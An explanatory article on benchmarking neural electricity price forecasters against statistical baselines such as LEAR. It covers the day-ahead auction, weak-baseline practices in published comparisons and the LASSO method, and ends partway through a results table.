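# Benchmarking neural forecasters against strong statistical baselines in electricity price forecasting

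## The forecasting task and the models that compete at it

Electricity price forecasting predicts prices on wholesale power markets, where generators sell electricity to the companies that supply homes, shops and factories. Power companies use the forecasts to decide when to run a plant, when to charge a battery and how much electricity to buy ahead. Lipiecki and Weron note in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) that even a modest gain in accuracy can have substantial economic value. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than two decades, but few used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with several layers, before 2018. In their review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) counted one deep learning paper in 2016, none in 2017, 11 in 2018 and 16 in 2019. Most of these papers claimed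 state-of-the-art accuracy, but the strength of such a claim depends on how good the models used for comparison were.

### The day-ahead auction

Europe's main short-term electricity market is the day-ahead auction, held once a day for every delivery period of the following day. Most sellers are generators, and most buyers are utilities and large retailers. Each sends the exchange orders stating how much electricity it would sell or buy, in which period, and at what price.

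Nord Pool's *Day-ahead market*, a page for customers of the Nordic exchange, gives a typical timetable. At 10:00 Central European Time, the exchange publishes how much capacity is free on the power lines between areas. Bidders must submit final orders by noon, and the exchange publishes prices at 12:45 or later. EPEX SPOT, whose German prices appear below, also closes its order book at noon and publishes prices from 12:57.

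An algorithm named Euphemia matches the orders of all the exchanges together. It covers 27 countries, according to Gillain (2026) of N-SIDE, the company that develops it. For each delivery period and each bidding zone (an area with a single price, such as Germany and Luxembourg together), the algorithm searches for the price at which supply and demand meet, within the limits of the grid. Every accepted seller in the zone receives that price, including those who would have sold for less. The most expensive plant needed to meet demand therefore sets the price, and that plant often burns gas.

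This one calculation sets all of the next day's prices. The orders share a deadline, and some of them tie several hours together. For example, the owner of a coal plant that is slow to start may offer a block of hours. Bids for one hour can therefore affect the price of another. Because a day-ahead auction produces all its prices at the same moment, forecasters can't use the 08:00 price to predict the same day's 09:00 price. On the Australian market, which sets a new price every five minutes, they can always use the latest price to predict the next one. Lipiecki and Weron conclude that the day-ahead prices for different hours, which are all based on the same information, should not be treated as unrelated series.

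### One forecast, from morning to result

If day d is Thursday 3 December 2026, a forecast of that day's German prices is useful to a bidder only before noon on Wednesday 2 December, day d-1. The forecaster can therefore use only the information available that morning.

On Wednesday morning, a forecaster predicting Thursday's prices already has all prices through the end of Wednesday, because Tuesday's auction set Wednesday's. Forecasts of Thursday's demand, wind and solar output are typically available too. Other inputs include Tuesday's closing prices for gas, coal, oil and carbon emission allowances, the day of the week, and any holiday. Inputs other than past prices are called exogenous variables.

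The inputs do not include Thursday's actual wind, which the bidders do not know either. SMARD, the German regulator's data site, explains in *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* that the forecast figures are the ones that matter, because the day-ahead market largely sets wholesale prices. A model that used the actual wind would have information that nobody had when the price formed.

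Jendrischik (2026) reported in *Strompreise in der Dunkelflaute* that onshore wind output was about 22 gigawatts at the start of that Wednesday and was forecast to fall below 12 gigawatts by late evening. Gas plants were already running at up to 18 gigawatts during the day, and gas was expensive. Germans call this kind of cold spell, with little wind or sun, a *Dunkelflaute*.

The auction closed at noon and set Thursday's average price at €558 per megawatt-hour, the highest daily figure in Germany since autumn 2022 (Enkhardt, 2026, *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*). The price peaked at €994.19 in the quarter-hour from 16:45 to 17:00. *Emergenza energia in Germania, prezzi elettrici alle stelle per colpa del meteo* (Caridi, 2026) reports a 135% rise from the day before, which implies an average of about €237 for Wednesday.

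A naive forecast, the simplest possible kind, would have done terribly. It repeats an earlier price, usually that of the same hour one week before, so its figure for Thursday at 18:00 is the price of the previous Thursday at 18:00. No earlier day of 2026 had averaged more than about €351, so copying any of them would have given a forecast more than €200 too low on average. A model that used the wind forecast at least had an indication that prices would be higher, but there were few similar days in the recent past from which to estimate how much higher.

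### What makes the prices hard to predict

Most days are calmer, and much of the variation is regular. Prices follow demand over the working day and the working week, and solar power now lowers them sharply around midday. In the summer of 2026, the average German price was €37 at midday and €192 in the evening, according to Gandhi and Burger (2026) of the research institute Fraunhofer ISE, in *66. Energy-Charts Talks*. A naive forecast captures such patterns quite well, which makes it a reasonable benchmark.

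Price spikes are the obvious difficulty in forecasting. Germany's highest price in 2024 was €936.28, and the authorities who examined that winter's peaks for signs of market abuse found none. Fuel costs alone do not explain such peaks. When evening prices passed €600 in November 2026, an analyst quoted in *Europe Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Collapses* (Brendel and Wertz, 2026) attributed them to "a certain scarcity in the system" as well as expensive gas.

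Prices can also fall below zero when inflexible plants and a lot of sun or wind together produce more power than buyers want, so that sellers pay to get rid of it. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), recorded negative prices in 573 of the 8,760 hours of 2025. ee-news.ch's *1Komma5°: 2026 auf dem Weg zum neuen Rekord bei negativen Strompreisen* (2026) reports a company's count of another 242 in the first five months of 2026. Negative prices rule out taking logarithms, a standard way to reduce spikes in a series, because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

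Perhaps the hardest feature of the task is that the relationships between inputs and prices change. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, the average price of gas in Germany rose from €33 to €84 per megawatt-hour, and that of electricity from €87 to €178. Gandhi and Burger estimate that an extra gigawatt of wind lowered the electricity price by €2.50 in the first autumn and by €5 in the second, because the gas it displaced had become much more expensive. A model fitted on 2025 data would have underestimated the effect of wind in autumn 2026 by half. Forecasters call this kind of shift a regime change.

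The effect of one input can also depend on another. In the same analysis, a one-euro rise in the gas price raised the electricity price by €1.90 when there was little wind, but by only €1.10 when there was a lot. Much of the argument for using neural networks is based on interactions like this.

### From 24 prices to 96

Until autumn 2025, forecasting one day in most of Europe meant forecasting 24 hourly prices. The joint European auction then switched to 15-minute prices, starting with the trading day of 30 September 2025, for delivery on 1 October (SDAC, 2025). The press release announcing the change referred to all European bidding zones, but an SDAC information paper (2025) lists Ireland as exempt for that year. Euphemia, the auction's algorithm, now calculates a separate price for each quarter-hour, so one day has 96 prices.

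The task is otherwise the same. *PriceFM*, a model that Yu and colleagues (2025) built for European markets, predicts 96 quarter-hourly prices from the data available before the same midday deadline. But quarter-hourly prices show a pattern that hourly prices hid, which Gillain describes as a sawtooth in the morning hours. Solar output climbs steadily through the hour, while many coal and gas plants still bid in blocks that begin and end on the full hour. Prices are therefore high in the first quarter-hour, when supply is short, and low by the last, when it is plentiful. Gillain expects the pattern to fade as bidders adapt. If it does, a model fitted on the first months of quarter-hourly data will have learned a pattern that is disappearing.

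The larger problem is a shortage of history. By early December 2026 there were 14 months of quarter-hourly prices from the joint auction. Lago and colleagues hold that a meaningful test should span at least a year, which would leave about two months for building the model. Early work at the new resolution has used much less test data. Dimitropoulos (2026), in *Forecasting Aggregated Hybrid Order Curves in the Day-Ahead Electricity Market*, forecast the supply curves of the Greek auction and evaluated the method on selected days between January and March 2026. Lipiecki and Weron, whose data run from 2017 to 2025, instead averaged all 15-minute series to hourly values. Evidence from long test periods still concerns hourly prices. Model rankings on hourly prices seem likely to carry over to quarter-hourly ones, though nobody can yet be sure.

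Hourly data need adjusting when the clocks change, because the day then has 23 or 25 prices. In *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Hornek and colleagues (2025) interpolate the missing hour in spring and average the two prices for the repeated hour in autumn.

### Two families of models

Statistical models of electricity prices are mostly linear regressions. Lago and colleagues write the general form as

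$$p_{d,h} = \theta_h X_{d,h} + \varepsilon_{d,h}$$

where $p_{d,h}$ is the price on day d in hour h, $X_{d,h}$ is the list of inputs, $\theta_h$ holds one coefficient for each input, and $\varepsilon_{d,h}$ is the part that the inputs leave unexplained. The coefficients carry the subscript h because each hour has its own set, so that wind can matter more at 18:00 than at 03:00.

In an invented example, a model forecasts the price at 18:00 by starting with €10, adding half of the price at 18:00 the day before and a fifth of the price at 18:00 a week before, then adding €1 for every gigawatt of forecast demand and subtracting €2 for every gigawatt of forecast wind. If the earlier prices were €100 and €90, and the forecasts are 60 gigawatts of demand and 20 of wind, the predicted price is 10 + 50 + 18 + 60 − 40, or €98. Real models have more inputs. LEAR, the field's standard statistical baseline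 (a model that new forecasters are compared with), has about 250 for each hour.

A neural network takes the same inputs and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer can output all the day's prices at once. The DNN, the field's standard neural baseline, has two layers between input and output.

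The nonlinear step separates the families. In the regression above, a gigawatt of wind lowers the price by €2 whatever gas costs. A statistician who suspects that wind matters more when gas is expensive can add the product of wind and the gas price as another input. A network can fit such an interaction from the data without anyone specifying it, but it has far more coefficients to estimate, and six years of history contain only about 2,190 days.

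### Fitting and scoring

The usual score for a price forecast is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of direction. If the forecasts are €80, €100 and €110 and the actual prices are €90, €100 and €90, the errors are €10, €0 and €20, so the MAE is €10.

To find out how a model would do on new days, researchers split the historical data by date. With data from 2019 to 2025, they might use the years up to 2022 as training data, to fit the model's coefficients. They could then use 2023 as validation data, to choose between versions of the model with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before fitting begins, such as the number of units in a layer. The last two years would be the test data, used only to score the model.

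This care guards against overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. For example, a model flexible enough to match the price jump after one power plant failure will fit past prices better but may forecast future prices worse.

Gandhi and Burger's figures illustrate the gap between a model's error on the data used to fit it and its error on new data. Their model adds up many small decision trees, one per round of fitting, and explains each day's average price from that day's fuel prices, demand and weather, so it is not a day-ahead forecast. On the 2,517 days used for fitting, the MAE was €26 after one round, €9 after 100 and €8 after 800. When they fitted the model only on data up to 2025 and applied it to 2026, the MAE was €15. Overfitting may not account for the whole difference, since gas was also unusually expensive in 2026.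 Whatever the cause, the €8 would have been a poor estimate of the model's error on new data.

More flexible models run a greater risk of this, and they take more work to tune and more computing time to fit. A linear regression can also use a wind forecast and a gas price, so a more flexible model is hardly necessary to improve on a forecast that repeats last week's prices for a day like 3 December. A comparison therefore needs to test whether the added complexity of a neural network makes it more accurate than a simple, well-tuned model.

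## How a weak baseline makes a neural forecaster look good

Lago and colleagues tested networks and linear models on two years of hourly Nord Pool prices ending in December 2018. Their most accurate single network, a DNN, had an MAE of 1.717 euros per megawatt-hour. How good that error looks depends on the model it is compared with.

The weekly naive forecast had an MAE of about 4.14, calculated from the network's MAE of 1.717 and its rMAE of 0.415 (its MAE divided by the naive forecast's). The four versions of LEAR differed only in their calibration window, the stretch of recent data used to fit the model, which was 8 weeks, 12 weeks, 3 years or 4 years. The best version had an MAE of 1.952, and a plain average of all four forecasts had an MAE of 1.738.

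| Baseline | MAE of the baseline | Error of the best single DNN (1.717) | Error of the average of four DNNs (1.667) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 4.14 | 58% lower | 60% lower |
| Best single LEAR | 1.952 | 12% lower | 15% lower |
| Average of four LEARs | 1.738 | 1.2% lower | 4.1% lower |

The best network, the prices and the error measure are the same in every row, so an author could truthfully report an improvement of 58%, 12% or about 1%, depending on the baseline. Only the last figure indicates what a power company that already averages linear models might gain by switching to this network.

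Even the 1.2% advantage overstates how well a single network performs, because it comes from the best of four. Lago and colleagues ran the same automatic tuning procedure four times from different random starting points and got networks with MAEs of 1.717, 1.808, 1.812 and 1.946. The four looked nearly identical on the validation data, so nobody could have known in advance which one to pick. Their mean MAE is 1.821, almost 5% higher than that of the averaged LEAR forecasts. A forecaster who trained only one network would probably have done worse than the linear models.

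Averaging helps networks too, and the average of the four DNN forecasts has an error of 1.667. In a like-for-like comparison, this is 4.1% lower than the averaged statistical baseline's error of 1.738.

### What published comparisons left out

Comparisons that demanding were rare when Lago and colleagues reviewed the field. They covered 28 deep learning papers and more than 100 papers on hybrid methods, published over roughly five years. A hybrid method chains several algorithms. One might split the price series into smoother components, another select the inputs, a third make the forecast, and a fourth search for good settings.

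The review found that statistical and machine learning researchers rarely compared their methods with the other group's best models. Papers on advanced statistical methods compared them with simple machine learning and concluded that statistics was better, while papers on new machine learning methods compared them with simple statistics and concluded the opposite. Even if all these results were correct, they would not show whether a good network beats a good regression.

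Lago and colleagues list 21 studies that included no well-established method and 19 more that used outdated or simplified ones. Zhang, Cheema and Srinivasan (2018) combined two types of neural network and compared the result only with two classical time series models that Lago and colleagues class as naive. Chinnathambi and colleagues (2018) tested a deep network on a single day, against one simpler network. Another paper from that year made no comparison.

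Lago and colleagues are not neutral judges, since they offer their own implementations of LEAR and the DNN as the remedy. But they cite every study they criticise, so anyone can check their criticisms. They also credit thorough comparisons. The 2018 study that introduced the DNN compared four deep learning models with 23 others, including 15 statistical methods and a commercial product, over a full year. The deep learning models were more accurate, but the study tested them on only one market.

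The consequences were worse for hybrid methods. Nobody had compared the hybrids with one another, or with LEAR or the DNN, and many papers never tested whether a component mattered by removing it. Lago and colleagues concluded that it was impossible to identify the best hybrid. A pipeline with five parts may get its accuracy from just one of them, or may be no more accurate than a linear regression that takes seconds to fit.

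### How a strong rival becomes a weak one

The simplest way to make a neural forecaster look good is to leave out the strong statistical model, though readers can at least spot the omission. A paper can also include a respected model in a form that is unlikely to outperform the neural forecaster.

A baseline can be weak because its hyperparameters were copied from another study. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a network to forecast French prices from past prices alone. They compared it with deep learning models from the 2018 study that introduced the DNN, which had tuned them for a different market with exogenous variables as inputs. According to Lago and colleagues, the French study kept the old hyperparameters. A network sized for several hundred inputs is unlikely to be the right size for far fewer, and the amount of regularization it needs also changes. The results table nevertheless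 shows the new network beating a published, state-of-the-art model.

Training a baseline badly can distort a comparison even more. A 2019 paper proposed a network that uses data from order books, the lists of bids and offers, and reported that it beat earlier deep learning models. Lago and colleagues compared the models' training and test errors using root mean square error, which weights large misses more heavily than MAE does. The new network and some simple models had errors of about 6 on the training data and between 9 and 12 on the test data, while the competing deep learning model had an error of 2 on the training data and 20 on the test data.

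Error normally rises somewhat from training data to test data, but the rival model's error grew tenfold, while the other models' errors grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The rival had badly overfitted its training data, so its test error is weak evidence of how well the same design could perform with proper training. A common safeguard is to stop training once the error on separate validation data stops falling. Readers could detect the overfitting only because the paper reported training errors as well as test errors.

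Outdated software can also weaken a baseline. In several papers on hybrid models, the comparison networks were built with a MATLAB toolbox that for years lacked activation functions and training algorithms that matter for price forecasting. Those comparisons underestimated neural networks, so weak baselines favour the newly proposed method, whether or not it uses deep learning.

### The linear model that beat the transformers

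The best-known case of a missing baseline comes from general time series forecasting. Around 2020, researchers began adapting transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to forecast hundreds of steps ahead. New versions appeared at leading conferences, each more accurate than the last.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with what they called an "embarrassingly simple" model:

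$$\hat{X} = W X$$

Here $X$ holds the last $L$ values of a series, $\hat{X}$ holds the next $T$ values, and $W$ is a table of $T \times L$ weights. Each forecast value is a weighted sum of the past values. A variant called DLinear first separates a smooth trend from the remainder and fits one such table to each. In one set-up DLinear had about 140,000 parameters, while FEDformer, the strongest of the transformers, had 20.7 million.

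The test used nine standard datasets, covering electricity consumption, road traffic, weather, exchange rates, influenza-like illness and the oil temperature of power-grid transformers. In most cases, the linear models' mean squared error was 20% to 50% lower than FEDformer's. For electricity consumption 96 hours ahead, the linear models' error was 0.140 and FEDformer's was 0.193. But on one of the oil temperature datasets, the gap was under 1% at the shortest horizon.

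Zeng and colleagues attribute researchers' failure to notice this for several years to the baselines they used. Earlier papers had compared transformers with models that forecast one step, feed the forecast back in as an input, and repeat, so that errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. The transformers forecast all steps at once. A good part of their advantage could have come from this difference, which does not depend on attention, since a linear model can also forecast all steps at once.

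The comparisons also lacked an even simpler baseline, repeating the last observed value. On exchange rates, it beat every transformer, with an error about 45% below FEDformer's. When Zeng and colleagues shuffled the order of the input values, the transformers forecast exchange rates just as well, which suggests that they had learned little from the order of events. On one oil temperature dataset, however, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%, so at least some transformers did use the order when the data had a clear repeating pattern.

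The comparison was somewhat uneven because the linear models received the last 336 values, while the transformers received only 96 and ran with their default settings. Zeng and colleagues defend the different input lengths by arguing that linear models need a long history, while these transformers tended to overfit when given one. Their experiments support this, since the transformers' errors stayed flat or grew as the history became longer. Careful tuning of the transformers might still have narrowed the gap.

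*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022) responded with PatchTST, a transformer that takes in short segments of a series instead of single values. It beat the earlier transformers and usually DLinear. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) agreed that a linear mapping accounts for much of the accuracy on the common datasets, but found that linear models do poorly on signals with no regular period and on multiple series with different periods. *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (2023) judged transformers "far from obsolete". Zeng and colleagues had established only that five published transformers were not accurate enough to justify their complexity on the datasets used in their own papers.

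Now that DLinear is a regular baseline, papers can no longer make a new model look best by leaving it out, but they have still reported wins in most settings. By mean squared error, PatchTST ranked first in 87.5% of the settings tested in its paper. The papers introducing TimeMixer and TimeXer, a transformer from 2024, reported up to 93.8% and 85.7%, respectively.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that long-term forecasting has no champions, put such claims to the test. They took DLinear and four newer models, gave each the same budget for tuning, and trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets. No model was consistently best. They then showed how easily an author could produce a winner:

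- With all 14 datasets, the transformer iTransformer led clearly, with an average squared error of 0.57 against 0.71 to 0.80 for DLinear, PatchTST and TimeXer. Without a single dataset of brain recordings, the four models scored between 0.48 and 0.51.
- On a smaller selection of six datasets, dropping one of the four forecast horizons made TimeXer, iTransformer or DLinear the winner, depending on which horizon was dropped.
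- In iTransformer's own paper, averaging four similar datasets into one had raised its share of wins from 33% to 71%.

Brigato and colleagues' own model, iPatch, had the best average rank of the six, but the differences in rank were not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.95, meaning that if the models were equally good, differences at least this large would be expected about 95% of the time.

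That doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because a test on only 14 datasets could miss a modest real advantage. On the brain recordings, the more complex iTransformer had an error 63% lower than DLinear's. But the overall result is hard to reconcile with a series of papers in which each new model beats its predecessors on almost every dataset. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extends the work to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks, and again finds that small changes in the set-up alter the conclusions.

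### Electricity prices as a machine learning benchmark

This literature also uses electricity prices. Lago and colleagues published their models with five benchmark datasets, each containing six years of hourly prices and two exogenous variables. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021), which presents the NBEATSx network, used all five because they are openly accessible. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also used them in *TimeXer* and say they followed the NBEATSx protocol, in which a model receives 168 hours of history and predicts the next 24.

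TimeXer had the lowest mean squared error on all five price datasets, averaging 0.307 against 0.330 for PatchTST in second place. The comparison also covered iTransformer, DLinear and six more deep or linear-layer models. It did not include LEAR or the DNN, although Wang and colleagues cite the review that supplied the data and recommends comparing new models with those two.

DLinear is not a substitute for LEAR as a baseline. TimeXer's average error was 16% below DLinear's, and Wang and colleagues attribute linear models' weak results to the importance of interactions between variables. However, DLinear forecasts each series only from its own past, so the comparison shows that a linear model without demand or wind data loses to a transformer that has them. LEAR is also linear, but it uses both exogenous variables, including their forecasts for the day whose prices it predicts.

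Wang and colleagues define the task so that TimeXer receives only past values of the exogenous variables. A model restricted in this way, forecasting the *Dunkelflaute* prices of 3 December 2026 on the morning before, would have had the recent wind forecasts but not the one for 3 December. This may be why the variables helped TimeXer so little. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with zeros, the average error rose only from 0.307 to 0.330, which matches PatchTST's error.

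Readers cannot make the missing comparison from the published tables. For Nord Pool, TimeXer's MAE is 0.268 and that of the averaged DNNs is 1.667, but the two must be on different scales, evidently because TimeXer's errors are computed on rescaled prices. TimeXer's test data also cover about 14 months instead of two years, and the number of test cases, 10,460, matches one forecast starting at every hour. A forecast that runs from 3 p.m. to 3 p.m. the next day does not correspond to any bidding decision in a day-ahead auction.

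It is therefore unclear whether TimeXer is more accurate than LEAR. The code library that accompanies the datasets includes LEAR and DNN forecasts for the last two years of each dataset. That period contains all of TimeXer's test data, so Wang and colleagues could have scored both baselines without fitting either.

### Why authors use weak baselines

Lago and colleagues mostly blame practical obstacles. Authors in the field seldom shared their code, and their data were often private. Anyone who wanted to compare a new model with a published one had to rebuild the published one from its description. This took time, and mistakes could lead to published results that wrongly made the original look poor. To avoid this work, many authors chose methods that were easy to program.

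This excuse has been much weaker for electricity prices since the open library was released. Its models tune automatically and require no expert knowledge. The slow part, searching for the DNN's settings, takes about a day on an ordinary laptop.

Habit may explain more of the recent cases. Wang and colleagues reproduced the competing models from the code repository of TimesNet, an earlier network from the same university. The repository holds deep learning models, which makes it easy to compare a new one with others of the same kind. Researchers also rely on earlier papers' conclusions. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* leaves out ARIMA, the classic statistical model, and several older networks because earlier papers had found transformers to be better at long horizons. Those papers introduced two of the transformers that Zeng and colleagues had just beaten with a linear model, and their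 comparisons were in dispute.

Researchers also have an incentive not to strengthen a baseline, because a stronger one is harder for their own model to beat. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes long-term forecasting research as a game in which models compete on fixed datasets and success means a lower error than the previous entry.

Sometimes a baseline is weak because every model was given the same short input in an attempt to be fair. The TimesNet paper gave every model 96 past values, and later papers kept the convention, including the TimeXer paper in its long-horizon tests. Zeng and colleagues had warned that their linear models underfit with short histories, missing patterns that a longer one would reveal. Abdelmalak (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, lists the choice of input length among the shortcomings that make comparisons in the field unreliable.

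Brigato and colleagues reduced DLinear's error on a weather dataset by 15% at the shortest horizon by tuning its settings, including the input length. On the same dataset, TimeXer's reported lead over DLinear was 9%, averaged over four horizons, with DLinear limited to the standard 96 input values.

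## The statistical baseline: how the LEAR model works

Baselines for electricity price forecasting range in strength from copying an earlier price to averaging several large regressions. LEAR became the standard statistical choice because it is accurate, quick to fit and free to use. Setting it up still involves several decisions, and a researcher who makes them carelessly ends up with a weak baseline that readers may trust because it is called LEAR.

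### From a copied price to a large regression

A common variant of the weekly naive forecast copies the previous day's prices for Tuesday to Friday, and prices from the same day a week earlier for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, since a Monday usually resembles the last Monday more than a Sunday. Uniejewski, Nowotarski and Weron (2016), in *Automated Variable Selection and Shrinkage for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, citing older studies, warn that poorly calibrated models lose to this variant surprisingly often.

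General-purpose methods for seasonal data are the next step up. Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values, giving older values less weight. ARIMA predicts a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after replacing the values with their changes. MSTL (multiple seasonal-trend decomposition using loess, a way of fitting smooth curves) splits a series into a slow trend, one repeating pattern for each cycle, and a remainder. Hourly prices have daily and weekly cycles, which last 24 and 168 hours. An MSTL forecast typically repeats the latest daily and weekly patterns and adds a simple forecast of the rest, often by exponential smoothing. MSTL normally doesn't use demand or wind forecasts, yet Lipiecki and Weron report that none of the six pretrained models in Hornek and colleagues' test significantly outperformed it.

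Specialists in electricity prices also build small regressions by hand, which the field calls expert models. One that many studies have used needs only eight inputs for each hour:

$$p_{d,h} = \theta_1 z_{d,h} + \theta_2 p^{\min}_{d-1} + \theta_3 p_{d-1,h} + \theta_4 p_{d-2,h} + \theta_5 p_{d-7,h} + \theta_6 D_{Sat} + \theta_7 D_{Sun} + \theta_8 D_{Mon} + \varepsilon_{d,h}$$

The inputs are the demand forecast $z_{d,h}$, the previous day's lowest price, and the prices at the same hour one, two and seven days earlier. Three more inputs indicate Saturday, Sunday and Monday, each equal to 1 on its day and 0 otherwise. Uniejewski, Nowotarski and Weron found that adding the previous day's midnight price greatly improved models of this kind. On British prices, for which they had no exogenous variables, an extended version with the midnight price beat every larger model they tried.

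LEAR selects its inputs automatically instead of relying on a specialist to choose them. It starts with a long list of possible inputs and uses a penalty to remove those that do not help. The strongest baseline averages several LEAR forecasts.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a new model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | One earlier price | It captures something beyond last week's pattern |
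| Exponential smoothing, ARIMA, MSTL | Mainly past prices | It does better than repeating cycles around a recent level, though perhaps only because it has wind or demand forecasts |
| Expert regression | Roughly 8 to 17 hand-picked inputs | More inputs or a more flexible form are worth having |
| One LEAR model | About 250 inputs, one calibration window | It finds something that a penalised linear regression misses |
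| Average of LEAR models | The same inputs, several windows | Its advantage exceeds what averaging cheap linear models would give |

The order of the table is only a rule of thumb. Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested many methods on prices from 2025. Exponential smoothing had an MAE of 9.51, far worse than the 5.79 of a seasonal naive forecast. An automatically selected ARIMA model with exogenous variables had an MAE of 4.64, better than LEAR's 5.02. On those data, beating only exponential smoothing would be weaker evidence for a new model than beating the naive forecast.

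### 24 regressions with 247 inputs each

LEAR fits a separate regression for each hour of the day. In the version of Lago and colleagues, the regression for 18:00 on Thursday 3 December 2026 would have started from these inputs, with quarter-hourly prices averaged to hourly ones:

- 96 past prices, which are all 24 prices of Wednesday 2 December, Tuesday 1 December, Monday 30 November and Thursday 26 November
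- 72 values of one exogenous variable, such as the demand forecast, for the 24 hours of 3 December, 2 December and 26 November
- 72 values of a second exogenous variable, such as the wind and solar forecast, for the same three days
- 7 indicators for the day of the week, of which only Thursday's equals 1

The other 23 regressions receive the same 247 inputs but have their own coefficients. The price at 18:00 can therefore depend on the wind forecast for 15:00, or on Wednesday's price at midnight. An expert model would include such links only if its designer had thought of them. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) compares LEAR with a very similar large regression and describes these cross-hour effects of exogenous variables as the main difference between the two.

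Separate regressions are slightly more accurate overall than a single model for the whole hourly series, but they leave little data for each. Sgarlato (2023), in *Statistical electricity price forecasting*, points out that a year of prices has 8,760 hours but only 365 auctions. With a calibration window of four years, each regression is fitted to 1,449 days, because the first week only supplies earlier prices. With a window of 8 weeks, it is fitted to 49 days and has 247 coefficients. Ordinary least squares, which minimises only the sum of squared errors, would then have infinitely many solutions that fit those 49 days perfectly.

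Least squares can fit a large regression poorly even with two years of data. *Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (Uniejewski, 2024) compared an expert model of about 17 inputs with a large regression, which had 277 inputs in Germany and 229 in Spain, over five years to the end of 2021. In Spain, the extra inputs raised the root mean square error from about 9.8 to 10.3 euros per megawatt-hour, but fitting the large model with a penalty lowered it to 9.4. In Germany, the extra inputs reduced the error from about 13.5 to 12.7 even without a penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further, to 11.9.

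### Shrinking the spikes

Before fitting anything, LEAR transforms the data so that a few extreme prices do not dominate the squared errors. The transformation first subtracts the median price $m$ and divides by $s$, a measure of how widely prices spread around the median. It then takes the inverse hyperbolic sine, or asinh, of the result:

$$x = \frac{P - m}{s}, \qquad \operatorname{asinh}(x) = \log\left(x + \sqrt{x^2 + 1}\right)$$

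Suppose the median is €80 and the spread is €40. A price of €100 becomes 0.5 after scaling and 0.48 after the asinh, so the asinh hardly changes ordinary prices. The peak of €994 on 3 December would become 22.9 after scaling but only 3.8 after the asinh. The function behaves almost like a logarithm for large values, but it also works for zero and negative prices. A price of −€40 becomes −3 and then −1.8. After the regression produces a forecast, the software reverses both steps to convert it back to euros.

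Other transformations serve a similar purpose. Uniejewski used one that replaces each price with its rank and maps the ranks onto a normal distribution. Uniejewski, Nowotarski and Weron could use plain logarithms because all the prices in their datasets were positive.

### How the LASSO chooses inputs

The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) fits a regression while charging for the size of its coefficients. Lago and colleagues write the quantity to minimise for hour h as

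$$\text{RSS} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{247} |\theta_{h,i}|$$

where RSS is the residual sum of squares, the sum of the squared errors over the calibration window, and λ sets how much each unit of coefficient costs. If λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. If λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero and the forecast is a constant.

The effect is easiest to see with a single input, standardised to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It also helps to write the objective as scikit-learn does, the Python library that Lago and colleagues use. The library divides the RSS by 2n, where n is the number of days, and calls the penalty α. If least squares would give the input a coefficient of b, the part of the objective that depends on the coefficient θ is

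$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - b)^2 + \alpha|\theta|$$

The first term is the loss of fit from moving away from b, and the second is the penalty term. With a penalty rate of 0.10 and a least-squares coefficient of 0.30, leaving the coefficient unchanged gives a total of 0.030. Reducing it to 0.20 adds 0.005 in lost fit but lowers the penalty term to 0.020, for a total of 0.025, the lowest possible. If the least-squares coefficient is 0.06, keeping it gives a total of 0.006, while setting it to zero gives only 0.0018. In general, this penalty moves every coefficient 0.10 towards zero and sets to zero any that would cross it, so weak inputs drop out of the model and strong ones stay with smaller coefficients.

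With 247 correlated inputs, the coefficients affect one another and no such shortcut exists. An algorithm named coordinate descent applies the rule to one coefficient at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through the inputs until little changes. (The two forms of the objective agree when λ = 2nα, so on 1,000 days a penalty of 0.10 in scikit-learn corresponds to a λ of 200. Anyone copying a penalty from another paper needs to know which form it used.)

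Uniejewski, Nowotarski and Weron counted how often each input stayed in their best model, which used a close relative of the LASSO penalty. No input stayed in for every day, hour and market. The demand forecast for the hour in question came closest, followed by the price 24 hours earlier. Late-evening prices from the previous day also stayed in often, while the average prices of the last three days almost never did. Much of this matches what specialists had already put into their small models, but they had given late-evening prices less weight.

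Other penalties can replace the LASSO. Ridge regression penalizes the square of each coefficient, which shrinks them all but removes none. The elastic net combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. Of the ten penalties that Uniejewski compared, the elastic net and one called LQ, which raises each coefficient to a power between 1 and 2, did slightly better than the LASSO on the large model. With fully automatic tuning, LQ's advantage was about 0.1% in Germany and 0.5% in Spain, which is too small to justify changing the standard baseline.

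### Averaging short and long memories

Lago and colleagues refit LEAR every day on each of its four calibration windows and average the results. The table shows the MAE over two years of test data in each of their five markets, in euros per megawatt-hour (dollars for PJM, an American market).

| Market | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 3 years | 4 years | Average of the four forecasts | Reduction from the best single window |
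|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 1.964 | 1.952 | 1.993 | 1.990 | 1.738 | 11% |
| PJM | 3.477 | 3.467 | 3.098 | 3.095 | 3.013 | 3% |
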